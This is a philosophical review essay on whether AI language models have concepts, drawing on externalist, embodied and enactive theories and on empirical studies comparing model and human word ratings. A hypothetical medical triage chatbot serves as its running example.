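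Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But these tests concern code, so they give the model no function that involves skin. Training with tools can involve things other than code. If an assistant's reward depends on whether an appointment appears in the clinic's calendar, its states could acquire the function of tracking appointments.

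Attaching a tool such as a thermometer to a finished model is not enough without further training, because the model's own states have the same history as before. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a tool-using system belongs to the language model, a planning module or the whole system as it works through a task. They also suggest that a model's contents might not match any human concept. For example, an AI medical assistant might have a state that tracks the complaints, including some rashes and some headaches, for which raters like to see a referral.

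### Internal structure that mirrors the world

A model's states can also be connected with the world through their structure. In a study Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produce similar activations in language models trained on text. The match with a standard map of perceived colours was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to the dates of events and the locations of places.

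As we saw with the apples, a match in structure isn't enough for representation, because such matches are too easy to find. Language models raise a further difficulty because their states might match the colours only indirectly, through the way people use colour words, just as a copy of a portrait can resemble the sitter even if the copyist has only seen the portrait.

Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the match, which involves two conditions. The first is that later processing must respond to the relations between the states. The hues of neurons, for example, might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to their slight differences in hue. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found evidence that language models respond to some relations. When a model names a country's capital, certain layers add a particular vector to the activations. In a simplified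 version with two units, adding (0, 3) to Poland at (5, 1) gives Warsaw at (5, 4), and adding it to China at (2, 1) gives Beijing at (2, 4). The researchers took the vector from a question about Poland's capital and added it when a model was about to name another country. The model often then gave that country's capital or became more likely to, though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition is that the model succeeds at its task because the structures match. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies. What counts as success depends on the task, which Williams identifies from the model's training history. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer from a model trained only to predict text, but not from one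 trained to give true answers.

Williams proposes finding out which structure a model exploits by studying cases where the text and the world differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which adjustment improved its performance more. A text predictor would perform better if it produced more probable text, even if that text were false.

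Chen and colleagues have done part of this. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's real location, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But Williams notes that they scored text predictors on truth instead of probability and didn't test the word patterns for comparison.

The main objection to relying on structure is that structure alone can't establish what a model's states refer to. If the states match both colours and colour words, we need to know the model's task to decide which match matters, and Williams identifies the task from the model's training. Structure can still help show whether a text predictor uses facts about the world to predict text, a question Butlin's argument left open.

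### Borrowing reference from other speakers

A third possible way to have concepts of things outside text is through a language community. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct him. According to social externalism, the meaning of the word in his community determines what his concept refers to, even though he only partly understands the word.

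Butlin argues that chatbots could borrow reference in this way too, and considers three accounts of how it works. On the first, from Burge and Putnam, people defer to experts. The triage system would be deferring to a user if it called a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, was corrected, and then stopped treating such drawings as tattoos. On the second, from Laura and François Schroeter, speakers share a concept because they take for granted that they are using a word for the same thing. The triage system would do this if it automatically connected a patient's word "shingles" with its own information about shingles.

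The third account comes from Fodor and Millikan, who compare other people to instruments. If I know that a curlew is nearby only because you recognise its call and tell me, my thoughts track curlews through you. Similarly, if an AI system has a state that becomes active when patients report headaches, that state would track headaches through the patients.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to systems that don't hold conversations. In their main example, a network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's roughly 150,000 connections don't seem to explain this. Cappelen and Dever start instead from its causal history, in which it learnt to match scores that human assessors had given earlier applicants. They also argue that existing externalist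 theories are too closely tied to human speakers to apply to AI without adaptation.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use externalism to argue that a language model's words can refer to things, because the words in its training text already had a history of people using them to refer.

Social externalism explains how two systems could share a concept even if their internals had little in common. One triage system might keep a patient's record in a database and another in the activations of a network, so their representations could differ in both geometry and mechanism. But if both systems connect their records with the word "rash" and accept correction from the same speakers, both refer to rashes.

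As with Twin Earth, identical systems could have different concepts. Burge imagines an exact double of his patient in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain pains in the thigh. The double also says he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is right. Two copies of the triage system could likewise have different concepts of a tattoo if one served a community that used the word for marker-pen drawings too. They would behave identically until a user corrected one of them.

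### Libraries and language users

The strongest objection to this third route is that words can refer even if the system that produces them has no concepts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the idea that language models are like libraries. A library contains sentences about rashes, but it doesn't have the concept of a rash. The sentences are about rashes because of the people who wrote them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence from a language model can inherit its meaning from human text. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore be right about the text predictor's words even if it has no concepts.

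But Lederman and Mahowald also find a problem with the comparison. Language models can introduce new names for new things. Suppose a patient describes an unusual patch of spots, and the triage system suggests calling it Orion and later asks whether Orion has grown. No earlier author used the name for that patch, so its reference can't come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald say we could explain such cases if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, which an interpretationist can attribute even to very simple systems. In this example, though, the patient may instead have given the name its reference by accepting the suggestion and using it.

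Social externalism doesn't solve the problem of the library by itself, because it explains what a concept refers to only if the system already has one. Butlin's triage system meets this condition because it has reusable states whose function is to track patients' symptoms. The community then helps determine which symptom each state is about.

On this account, a language user has to connect words with reusable states, use those states for more than choosing likely words, and adjust them when other speakers correct it. Typed conversation alone can't show whether a system does this. The text predictor gives the same replies as the triage system, so it would also apologise for calling the drawing a tattoo and change its advice, but the correction might have changed only its estimate of which words come next.

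Some accounts of meaning also require certain intentions. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learnt it from. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and what a speaker intends to communicate. If these intentions require a mind like ours, it is doubtful that the triage system has them. Butlin's account of deference requires only a disposition to follow other people's usage. Developers have good reason to build this disposition into a medical chatbot, because one that used words in its own way would give bad advice.

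## Do concepts depend on having senses and a body?

The triage system has never seen a rash or felt one itch. Its states might still refer to rashes if one of the accounts in the last section is right. But embodied theories hold that concepts depend on sensory, motor or bodily systems. They imply that the triage system lacks something, and some versions imply that it lacks the concept of a rash itself.

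### Thinking of a hammer

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed the best-known embodied theory in 1999. When someone uses a hammer, the brain areas for sight, touch, sound and movement are active and store traces of the experience. On Barsalou's view, thinking of a hammer later partly re-runs this activity, a process he called simulation. The thinker faintly sees the hammer's head, feels its weight and prepares to swing it, usually without noticing. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* contrasts this theory with the older view that concepts are amodal symbols, which work like words in a mental language and don't belong to any of the senses.

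Simulations can be reused, as concepts have to be. Someone who has handled hammers and glasses can combine the traces of those experiences to imagine a glass hammer. The theory also covers abstract concepts, because people can re-run feelings and social situations as well as sights and movements. To think about art, someone might re-run the sight of a painting, the sound of a concert and a feeling of awe.

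The strong version of the theory says that such re-running constitutes the concept, so a system that can't do it has no concept of a hammer. The weak version says only that re-running enriches the concept. Suppose a robot that has driven thousands of nails and a chatbot that has only read about hammers give the same answer to every typed question. If the robot re-runs its hammering and the chatbot has nothing to re-run, only the robot has the concept on the strong version. On the weak version both can have it, though their conceptions of hammers differ.

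### Does the brain activity do any work?

Some of the main evidence comes from brain scans. In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller found that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex in or near the areas that control the tongue, fingers and feet. Behavioural experiments also provide evidence. People are quicker to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that leaves can rustle than after confirming that cranberries can be tart, as though switching from taste to hearing took time. In another well-known experiment, people seemed to respond faster to sentences such as "Art gave you the pen" if they answered by moving a hand towards themselves, but when 18 laboratories repeated it, none found a reliable effect.

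In 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected that the brain activity may accompany thought without being part of it. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but they didn't recognise the bell by salivating. Similarly, someone might understand "kick" through an amodal symbol, with activity then spreading to the area that controls the leg. Defenders of embodied theories reply that the motor activity begins about a fifth of a second after the word appears, which seems too early for it to be a result of understanding the word. But activity can spread between connected areas very quickly, so the timing doesn't settle the question.

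Brain damage is better evidence, for the same reason that changing a network's activations is better evidence than a probe. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that damage to the motor cortex makes it harder for people to process action words, so the motor system seems to contribute something. But some people with apraxia, who can no longer use a hammer properly after a stroke, can still name one and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza concluded that the concept can survive without the movements. They proposed that sensory and motor information enriches a concept's abstract core, a view close to the weak version.

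A defender of the strong version can answer that people with apraxia can still mentally replay the sight and sound of hammering. This is hard to rule out with human patients because nobody has lost every sense, whereas a language model that learnt only from text never had any.

### What the theory predicts

The strong version alone doesn't predict what such a model will output, because someone who thinks that concepts consist of simulations can deny that a chatbot has concepts, however fluent it is. To get a prediction, we have to add the assumption that simulation supplies information that is hard to get from text. A system without senses should then match people on features that don't directly involve the senses, such as whether hammers are pleasant or dangerous, but do badly on how much people experience hammers through touch or arm movements.

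The weak version makes the same prediction, so success wouldn't tell us which version is right. Failure wouldn't refute either version if text contained plenty of sensory information. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language, and point out that if it is deeply embedded, the boundary between the two blurs.

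### Rating four thousand words

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by asking four language models to rate words on 18 features. People had rated the same words on these features in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on text and images. Seven features were non-sensory, such as how good or exciting something is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned actions with a body part, such as the hand or foot. The models rated 4,442 words on all 18 features and about 1,100 more on only the non-sensory ones.

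*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the correlations between the two GPT models' ratings and the average human ratings.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory features (median of seven) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor features (median of eleven) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
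| How much people experience it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Because average ratings hide disagreement between people, Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. Across four models and seven non-sensory features, the models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons. They met it in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and GPT-4 was the model in all six of those cases. This pattern fits the prediction, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was.

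The researchers also looked for an effect of training on images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely tied to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine, and least for features like taste, as expected if training on images helps. How closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

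But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their main finding, since DeepSeek-V3 also had trouble with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 learnt from text alone, so its performance counts against the explanation based on images.

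### Newer models

The GPT ratings date from mid-2023. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 newer models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. The words and questions differed, so the correlations aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, but the gap for the senses has clearly narrowed. Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.89 with people on colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.87.

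These two models can process images, but other results suggest that a model can learn from text alone to predict how people will rate sensory features. The larger version of Llama 3.1, a family trained only on text, scored 0.73 on these features, though the smaller version scored −0.16. Qwen 3 8B, also trained only on text, scored 0.81, while a model of the same size and family that had trained on images as well scored 0.30. Nobody designed these pairs as a controlled comparison, so they don't show that training on images lowers the score.

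Models are still weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, Claude Opus 4.6 0.39 and GPT-5.4 0.43 on how strongly each noun relates to self-motion. Some much smaller models did better, so the problem doesn't seem to go away with size. However, this was a single question, whereas Xu and colleagues asked about five parts of the body.

Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list any four properties, situations or associations for each abstract noun, instead of rating it. The researchers sorted the answers into types, such as feelings and word associations, and compared how often people and models gave each type for each word. The highest average correlation with people was 0.375, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers resembled one another's more than they resembled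 people's.

These words were all abstract, so the result is odd if we expect models to do well on anything that isn't sensory. It is compatible with Barsalou's theory, which bases abstract concepts partly on feelings, which language models may not have. But the same models' ratings of how strongly a word relates to emotion matched people's fairly well, so the models had this information and didn't use it when nothing in the task called for it.

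### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied activations instead of ratings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they gave Llama 3 70B a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. The model had learnt only to predict text. With 24 examples to follow, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the activations from which it produced each word as its representation of the thing defined.

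The similarities between these representations stayed almost the same when the examples changed. Among 67 models, those that did well at the task had similar geometries, while those that did poorly differed from one another. The representations also predicted many human judgements. For 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed of animals, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

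The researchers also fitted a linear map from the model's activations to brain scans of people looking at pictures of the same objects. The map predicted activity in many brain areas, including some that handle the early stages of vision. As with the networks that relied on a single pixel, though, this match doesn't show that the model and the brain share a mechanism.

The clearest mismatch was in a task where people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would get 33%, and the ceiling is about 68% because people don't always agree. The largest gaps involved colour, followed by texture and shape, which is roughly what an embodied theory would predict. But some of the gap may come from the model's input, since people saw pictures while the model was given descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite",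 which doesn't mention a colour.

### What people born blind know about colour

A model that doesn't know that two things have the same colour may lack the concept of colour, or it may just lack some facts about colours. People blind from birth are a useful comparison because they have learnt about colour without seeing it.

Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which blind people represent colours much as sighted people do, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which blind and sighted people's knowledge of colour differs markedly. Experiments by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and others suggest that both descriptions of the evidence are right. In 2019, they reported that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the size, shape and texture of animals but not about their colour. Colour was the easiest of these properties for sighted people to put into words, so the blind participants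 hadn't simply memorised descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

In 2021, the researchers asked blind and sighted people for explanations as well as facts about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are likely to be the same colour, while two cars may well differ. They also gave similar reasons, for instance that a stop sign's colour helps it do its job, whereas a car works equally well in any colour.

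Someone who can reason like this has the concept of colour. They can apply it to unfamiliar objects, use it in explanations and accept a correction about bananas. They lack part of the usual conception. This counts against the strong version of Barsalou's theory, at least for colour, because people who have never seen a colour have no visual experience of it to re-run. A defender could say that these people re-run other experiences, such as hearing others talk about colours. But if that is enough, reading about colours might be enough too, and then the theory no longer rules out language models having the concept.

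Blind people may lack the concept of what it is like to see a colour. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Some philosophers conclude that she gains a new concept. It would be a concept of the experience, since she could already think about red things and the colour red.

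The same distinction helps interpret the results for language models. Suppose a model gives too low a rating for how much people experience hammers with their hands, but can explain how to grip one, why a heavy head drives nails better and what happens if you miss. The low rating then looks like a gap in its conception of hammers. We would have more reason to think that it lacked the concept if its mistakes spread to everything it said about hammers, or if it couldn't use a correction. The comparison with blind people is imperfect, though, because they still have bodies and other senses. Their knowledge of colour shows that people can have a concept without the sense most closely connected with it, but it doesn't show that having a concept is possible without any senses.

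### What a matching rating is worth

Ratings are behaviour, so the second section's points about inferring concepts from behaviour apply to them. A lookup table of people's average ratings would get a perfect score. The original instructions also ask "to what extent do you experience" something through a sense or action. When Xu and colleagues gave these instructions to the models, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". As a result, the human raters reported their own experience, while the models estimated people's experience in general. The researchers reply, correctly, that a model still has to use its own representations to answer, but someone who has never tasted a durian can also estimate how strongly other people taste it.

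A low score can also be misleading. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, even though the model can process images. After further training on human ratings of 2,358 English words, it scored above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor features when tested on a separate set.

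The training gave the model no new senses, and it may have taught the model only how people use the rating scale, though some results suggest the model learnt more. A version trained on Dutch ratings of sensory features also improved on English words and on motor features absent from its training. Another version was trained on sensory information in the form of questions and answers, and for many features its ratings hardly improved. What the models learnt therefore carried over to another language, but not reliably to another kind of task. Neither the low score before training nor the high score afterwards is strong evidence about whether the model has the concept of a hammer.

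*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests the more direct approach of comparing the representations of models with and without grounding. If the representations don't differ measurably, there is little reason to think grounding matters. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions of the same models further trained with images. The versions trained with images were often better at written questions that depend on knowing what kind of thing something is. Their knowledge of categories had barely changed, but they were mainly better at using it.

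Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, came closer to testing for simulation. They gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in a jumbled order, and asked them to count each shape. This is easy with the finished picture, and a person given only the code might try to visualise it. Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, which had trained on images, did far better with the picture than with the code. Given only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more information about the shapes in their activations than in those of the text-only models. Although they could use a picture, they didn't seem to form anything like one while reading the code.

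Singh and colleagues then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the activations it would have had if it had also been given the picture. They never gave it the number of shapes, but it became much better at counting them from the code. This is a rough artificial version of what Barsalou describes, since the model re-creates the effects of seeing a picture without being given one. Another model might count the shapes equally well by calculating the angles. On the strong version of the theory, this kind of difference could determine whether two systems that give the same answers share the concept of a rectangle, while on the weak version they could share the concept but work with it differently.

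## What do enactive theories imply for systems without bodies?

Barsalou's theory still places concepts in the head, as traces of experience that the brain can re-run. Enactive theories hold that cognition is skilled or self-maintaining interaction with an environment, not the building of inner models. If that is right, comparing the insides of two networks may not show whether they share concepts.

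The name "enactive" comes from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. At least three theories now use the name, and they disagree about what a system without a body lacks.

### Perceiving as a skill

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed the sensorimotor theory in 2001. When you look at a lemon, light reaches you only from the near side, yet you seem to see a whole fruit. They argue that this is because you know, without thinking about it, how the view would change if you moved. Stepping closer would make the lemon fill more of your view, and turning it would bring the pointed end round. On this theory, perceiving is using this knowledge. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote Noë's summary that "what we perceive is determined by what we do", and add his point that a creature can gain this knowledge only by moving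 itself.

In enactive theories, a concept is a skill. Having the concept of a lemon would include being able to find lemons, recognise them from any side and tell them from limes by squeezing them. The brain contributes to this skill as it does to riding a bicycle, but the skill also involves hands, eyes and lemons, so calling it an internal concept would be misleading. Two people could have the same skill even if the geometry of their brain activity differed.

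A chatbot's output affects its next input, but mastering this loop can't give it a grasp of what it writes about. The chatbot writes a reply one token at a time and reads everything so far before choosing the next. Each new token appears at the end of the text, and this rule is the same whether the text is about lemons or tax.

The loop through the user is more promising. When the triage system asks whether the red patch on a patient's calf is swollen, the answer depends on the calf. A good questioner also knows which answers to expect after which others. But the patient does the looking and pressing, so the system's skill is in questioning people and involves rashes only indirectly.

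An agent that acts in software comes closer to having sensorimotor skills. Suppose a coding agent can see 100 lines of a 1,000-line file at a time. If it scrolls down ten lines from the top, lines 11–100 move up and lines 101–110 appear. If the agent uses such regularities to find its way around, and notices when the display doesn't change as it should, it has something very like a sensorimotor skill. But the skill is with files, and using it to read recipes wouldn't give the agent a similar skill with lemons.

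Giving a model pictures doesn't help much either. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that a model that analyses a still picture doesn't explore anything. An assistant that could enlarge parts of the picture and look again would be exploring, but only the picture, so it couldn't see the far side of a lemon in it.

Froese and Ziemke think the sensorimotor theory is incomplete, because exercising a skill requires an agent that intends to do something. A loop between sensors and motors doesn't by itself distinguish an action from an accidental movement. They take the missing part from the second theory.

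### Having something at stake

The second theory, which Varela, Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed, begins with living things. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar, and chemical reactions inside it use the sugar to build its membrane and the other parts that keep the reactions going. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it sustains this process, and a poison is bad because it would stop it, so nobody has to decide which is good and which is bad.

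The theory uses three terms for what is special about the bacterium. Autonomy means that a system's processes produce and maintain one another and so keep the system distinct from its surroundings. Engineers often use the word differently, calling a machine autonomous if it runs without supervision. Precariousness means that the system's processes would run down if it stopped its activity. Sense-making means that the system regulates its interactions with the environment according to what matters for its own continuation, as the bacterium does when it swims towards sugar.

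Froese and Ziemke turn these ideas into two requirements for an artificial agent. The first, constitutive autonomy, is that the agent must produce and maintain its own identity. The second, adaptivity, is that it must regulate its interactions in relation to the limits within which it can continue to exist. Without adaptivity, a system could maintain itself until conditions became fatal without responding as they got worse.

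On this theory, a concept would be a stable way for a creature to make sense of things across many situations. It depends on how the creature works inside, but its meaning lies in the relation between the creature and its surroundings. For example, the same molecule can be food for one creature and useless to another, so examining the molecule alone can't show whether it is food.

This theory gives different results from theories on which content depends on history. Swampman would make sense of his surroundings from the first minute, because he would have to breathe to stay alive. Neither the sugar orchard's network nor the colour orchard's would do so, even after years of training. The two networks wouldn't differ in what their states mean to them, because nothing would mean anything to either network.

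### Why a reward is held not to suffice

An observer can describe a system's behaviour as aiming at a goal even if the goal belongs only to the designer. So the target that training gives a network may not be the network's own, though it can seem arbitrary to say so. Froese and Ziemke start with the example of a thermostat. It acts as if it wanted the room to be at 20 °C, but a person chose that temperature, and the thermostat would work just as well at 5 °C.

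Froese and Ziemke argue that building the goal into the system doesn't solve the problem. They discuss a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view, these inputs count as hunger and thirst only to someone watching the robot.

A loss function, the formula for error that training reduces, is open to the same criticism. If a programmer changes one sign in a training program so that it increases the error instead, the network will learn to give wrong answers, but this won't threaten its existence. A bacterium would die if its responses were reversed so that it swam away from sugar and towards poison. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call the loss function extrinsic to the system.

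A network's survival depends on its answers only because developers delete networks that perform badly. The network does nothing to hold itself together, and its weight file stays on the disk whether or not anyone runs it. Froese and Ziemke take this contrast with organisms from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist.

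The contrast is less sharp than Jonas suggests. Some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with almost no detectable activity and then revive. An enactivist can say that a dormant spore isn't making sense of anything, but then the ability to stop and restart doesn't separate machines from organisms. The remaining difference is that bacteria, unlike chatbots, build and repair their own parts.

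The claim that this difference is the source of all meaning goes further. Froese and Ziemke admit that it doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. *Living systems* criticises the claim from within a closely related tradition, autopoietic theory, which treats living systems as self-producing. It argues that the dynamics between an organism and its environment don't justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. If that is right, the bacterium's purposes may be as much an observer's description as the thermostat's.

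### Is a language model an agent?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply a version of the second theory to language models. They set three conditions for being an agent and use the bacterium as their example of a system that meets all three.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself | Builds its own membrane and parts | People build and maintain it |
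| Normativity: its own activity determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poison damages it | Developers choose the objective |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its interaction with the environment | Swims towards sugar and absorbs it | Mostly responds to prompts |

For the first condition, it isn't clear what the system is. It could be the weights, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running. The third condition excludes benefits that a system doesn't bring about itself, as when a nurse turns a patient over in bed.

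They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions but only partly fail the third, because a model's earlier output affects what it writes next. Developers can strengthen this effect by giving the model a memory, a plan, tools or other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without such additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. The comparison also shows why the first two conditions matter. Notes restore the man's agency because he already has aims of his own, whereas on their account a model with equally good notes would still have no aims of its own.

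Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. They say models don't notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. Developers now train models to write out and check their reasoning before they answer, so a model can correct itself without the user asking. They discuss this training, and say it gives a model's output the structure of purposeful activity without the purpose. But they shouldn't treat a lack of self-correction as evidence against agency if they wouldn't treat self-correction as evidence for it. Their case depends instead on the claim that models don't sustain themselves.

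They also reject the view that language models are trivial. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which resembles Lederman and Mahowald's comparison, but emphasise that this library can carry out tasks. They think a conversation with it can be a real experience for the user, who supplies the missing partner much as people do when rehearsing an argument with an absent friend.

Enactivists use the term "participatory sense-making" for conversations between people, in which the exchange itself helps to create the meaning. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) similarly argues that exchanges with a language model are a different kind of sense-making, which it calls "susceptive". The model has no linguistic agency, so the person has to do more to keep the conversation meaningful. If so, two chatbots with identical transcripts might seem to share a concept partly because their users read the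 same concept into both.

### Language as an activity

A bacterium makes sense of sugar but has no concept of a lemon. The second theory therefore has to explain how creatures get from staying alive to having such concepts, and many enactivists appeal to language to explain this.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, criticise two assumptions behind claims about what language models can do: that a language such as English is a complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. They hold that language is something people do together, and that it involves embodiment, participation and precariousness, all of which language models lack. One of their examples is "algospeak", wording such as "unalive" for "kill" that people use online to get past automatic moderation. A model can learn "unalive" once enough people have written it, but it risks nothing,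 whereas the people who invented such words could have lost their accounts or their audience if they had chosen badly.

Their first criticism does little to show that models lack particular concepts. Nobody speaks the whole of English, and a child can have the concept of a lemon with a vocabulary of a few hundred words. The point about risk is more relevant, but it needs an argument that understanding a word requires having something to lose. People who play word games for fun understand the words even though they have nothing to lose. An enactivist would answer that the players learnt those words in situations that mattered to them, so the stakes are in their history rather than in what they are doing now.

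Anthony Chemero, who works on embodied cognition, argues in a short comment, *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), that language models can't replace all scientific theories of cognition, which must study people as embodied and social animals. SciTechDaily reports that he thinks models aren't intelligent in the way humans are because they "don't give a damn", whereas living beings care about their survival and their world.

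This is a claim about how humans are intelligent, and it leaves room for other ways of being intelligent. University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) reports that Chemero accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense. He also says that models don't know what their words mean, and mentions that they make things up and need far more training than people do. But people with bodies make things up too, and slow learning doesn't show that the learner ends up without concepts. His argument depends largely on whether meaning requires caring, which a short comment can't establish.

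### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a third theory, radical enactivism, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that basic minds have no content. When someone reaches for a cup, their hand adjusts to its shape and distance, but nothing in them has to describe the cup truly or falsely. Like most philosophers, they think carrying information isn't enough for content.

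Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct a creature's responses at something. On their view, a frog that snaps at flies is responding to flies but has no inner state with the content that there is a fly. They differ in this from Millikan and other defenders of teleosemantics, who use the same evolutionary history to explain content.

Some enactivists think content arises when people take part in shared practices, especially linguistic ones, in which claims can be right or wrong and others can correct them. A concept would then be an ability that people acquire by joining these practices. On this view, it makes no sense to attribute internal concepts to a basic mind, one that hasn't joined such practices. Someone who has learnt a language does have concepts, but only as a participant in the practice, and a brain scan wouldn't find their content in any particular brain state.

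A language model seems to be the reverse of a basic mind. It has no body, but it has been trained on an enormous record of the practices that are supposed to give rise to content. Could it have content without a basic mind underneath?

A model's sentences could have content, just as the sentences in a book do. For the model itself to have thoughts with content, it would have to take part in the social practice that gives sentences their content. Whether it can depends on what taking part requires. Children join in by using abilities they already have, such as following someone's gaze and responding to approval. If these abilities are only how humans join, a model might join differently, through text and correction. But if thinking with content consists of putting such basic abilities to a new use, a model without them cannot take part, however well it writes.

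The second reading fits the theory better, because Hutto and Myin describe minds with content as built on basic minds. But an account of how humans came to have content doesn't rule out other systems acquiring it differently. On the first reading, two models that played the same part in the same practice would share their concepts, however different their activations were.

*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (Wallis, 2026) takes a different enactivist position, claiming that current language models don't understand language "but they *do* it". Wallis follows Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and compares some communication to two people moving a sofa, where one stops and the other pauses without either using a symbol. He proposes that models use words in something like this way and don't form distributed representations. The claim about representations is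 hard to accept, because the Othello network relies on an internal record of the board, and a system can be skilled at using words partly because it has representations.

### Simulated bodies, robots and software agents

If a system lacks a body, engineers could try to supply one, and an inexpensive way is to simulate it. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes virtual agents in virtual worlds built with video-game software. In one scenario, two virtual toddlers, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes outside their granny's house at night. Each infers that there is some new kind of animal and opens a mental file for it, which Abby labels Ω and Billy labels Ψ.

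Oved and colleagues leave open whether such agents would have minds or only simulate them, as a program can simulate a hurricane without making anything wet. They mention in a footnote that the software that runs an agent is outside the agent's virtual world. For an enactivist this is a serious defect, because a virtual toddler could starve while the program that controls it carried on unharmed. Starvation therefore doesn't threaten the system that does the processing.

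Their own requirement is instead that an agent treat its sensory input as coming from an outside world and try to explain it. A brain in a vat could do this without any contact with real objects. They say language models don't do it, because the models don't treat text as something a speaker meant or images as having outside causes. But that is a claim about what happens inside the models, and establishing it would take experiments on their activations.

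Someone who can see the whole virtual world can list each toddler's file and describe how it relates to the coyotes. Oved and colleagues think there is then no need to ask whether Abby and Billy have the same concept. This works for a world whose builders decided which animals are coyotes, but for real systems we would still want to know which relations to compare.

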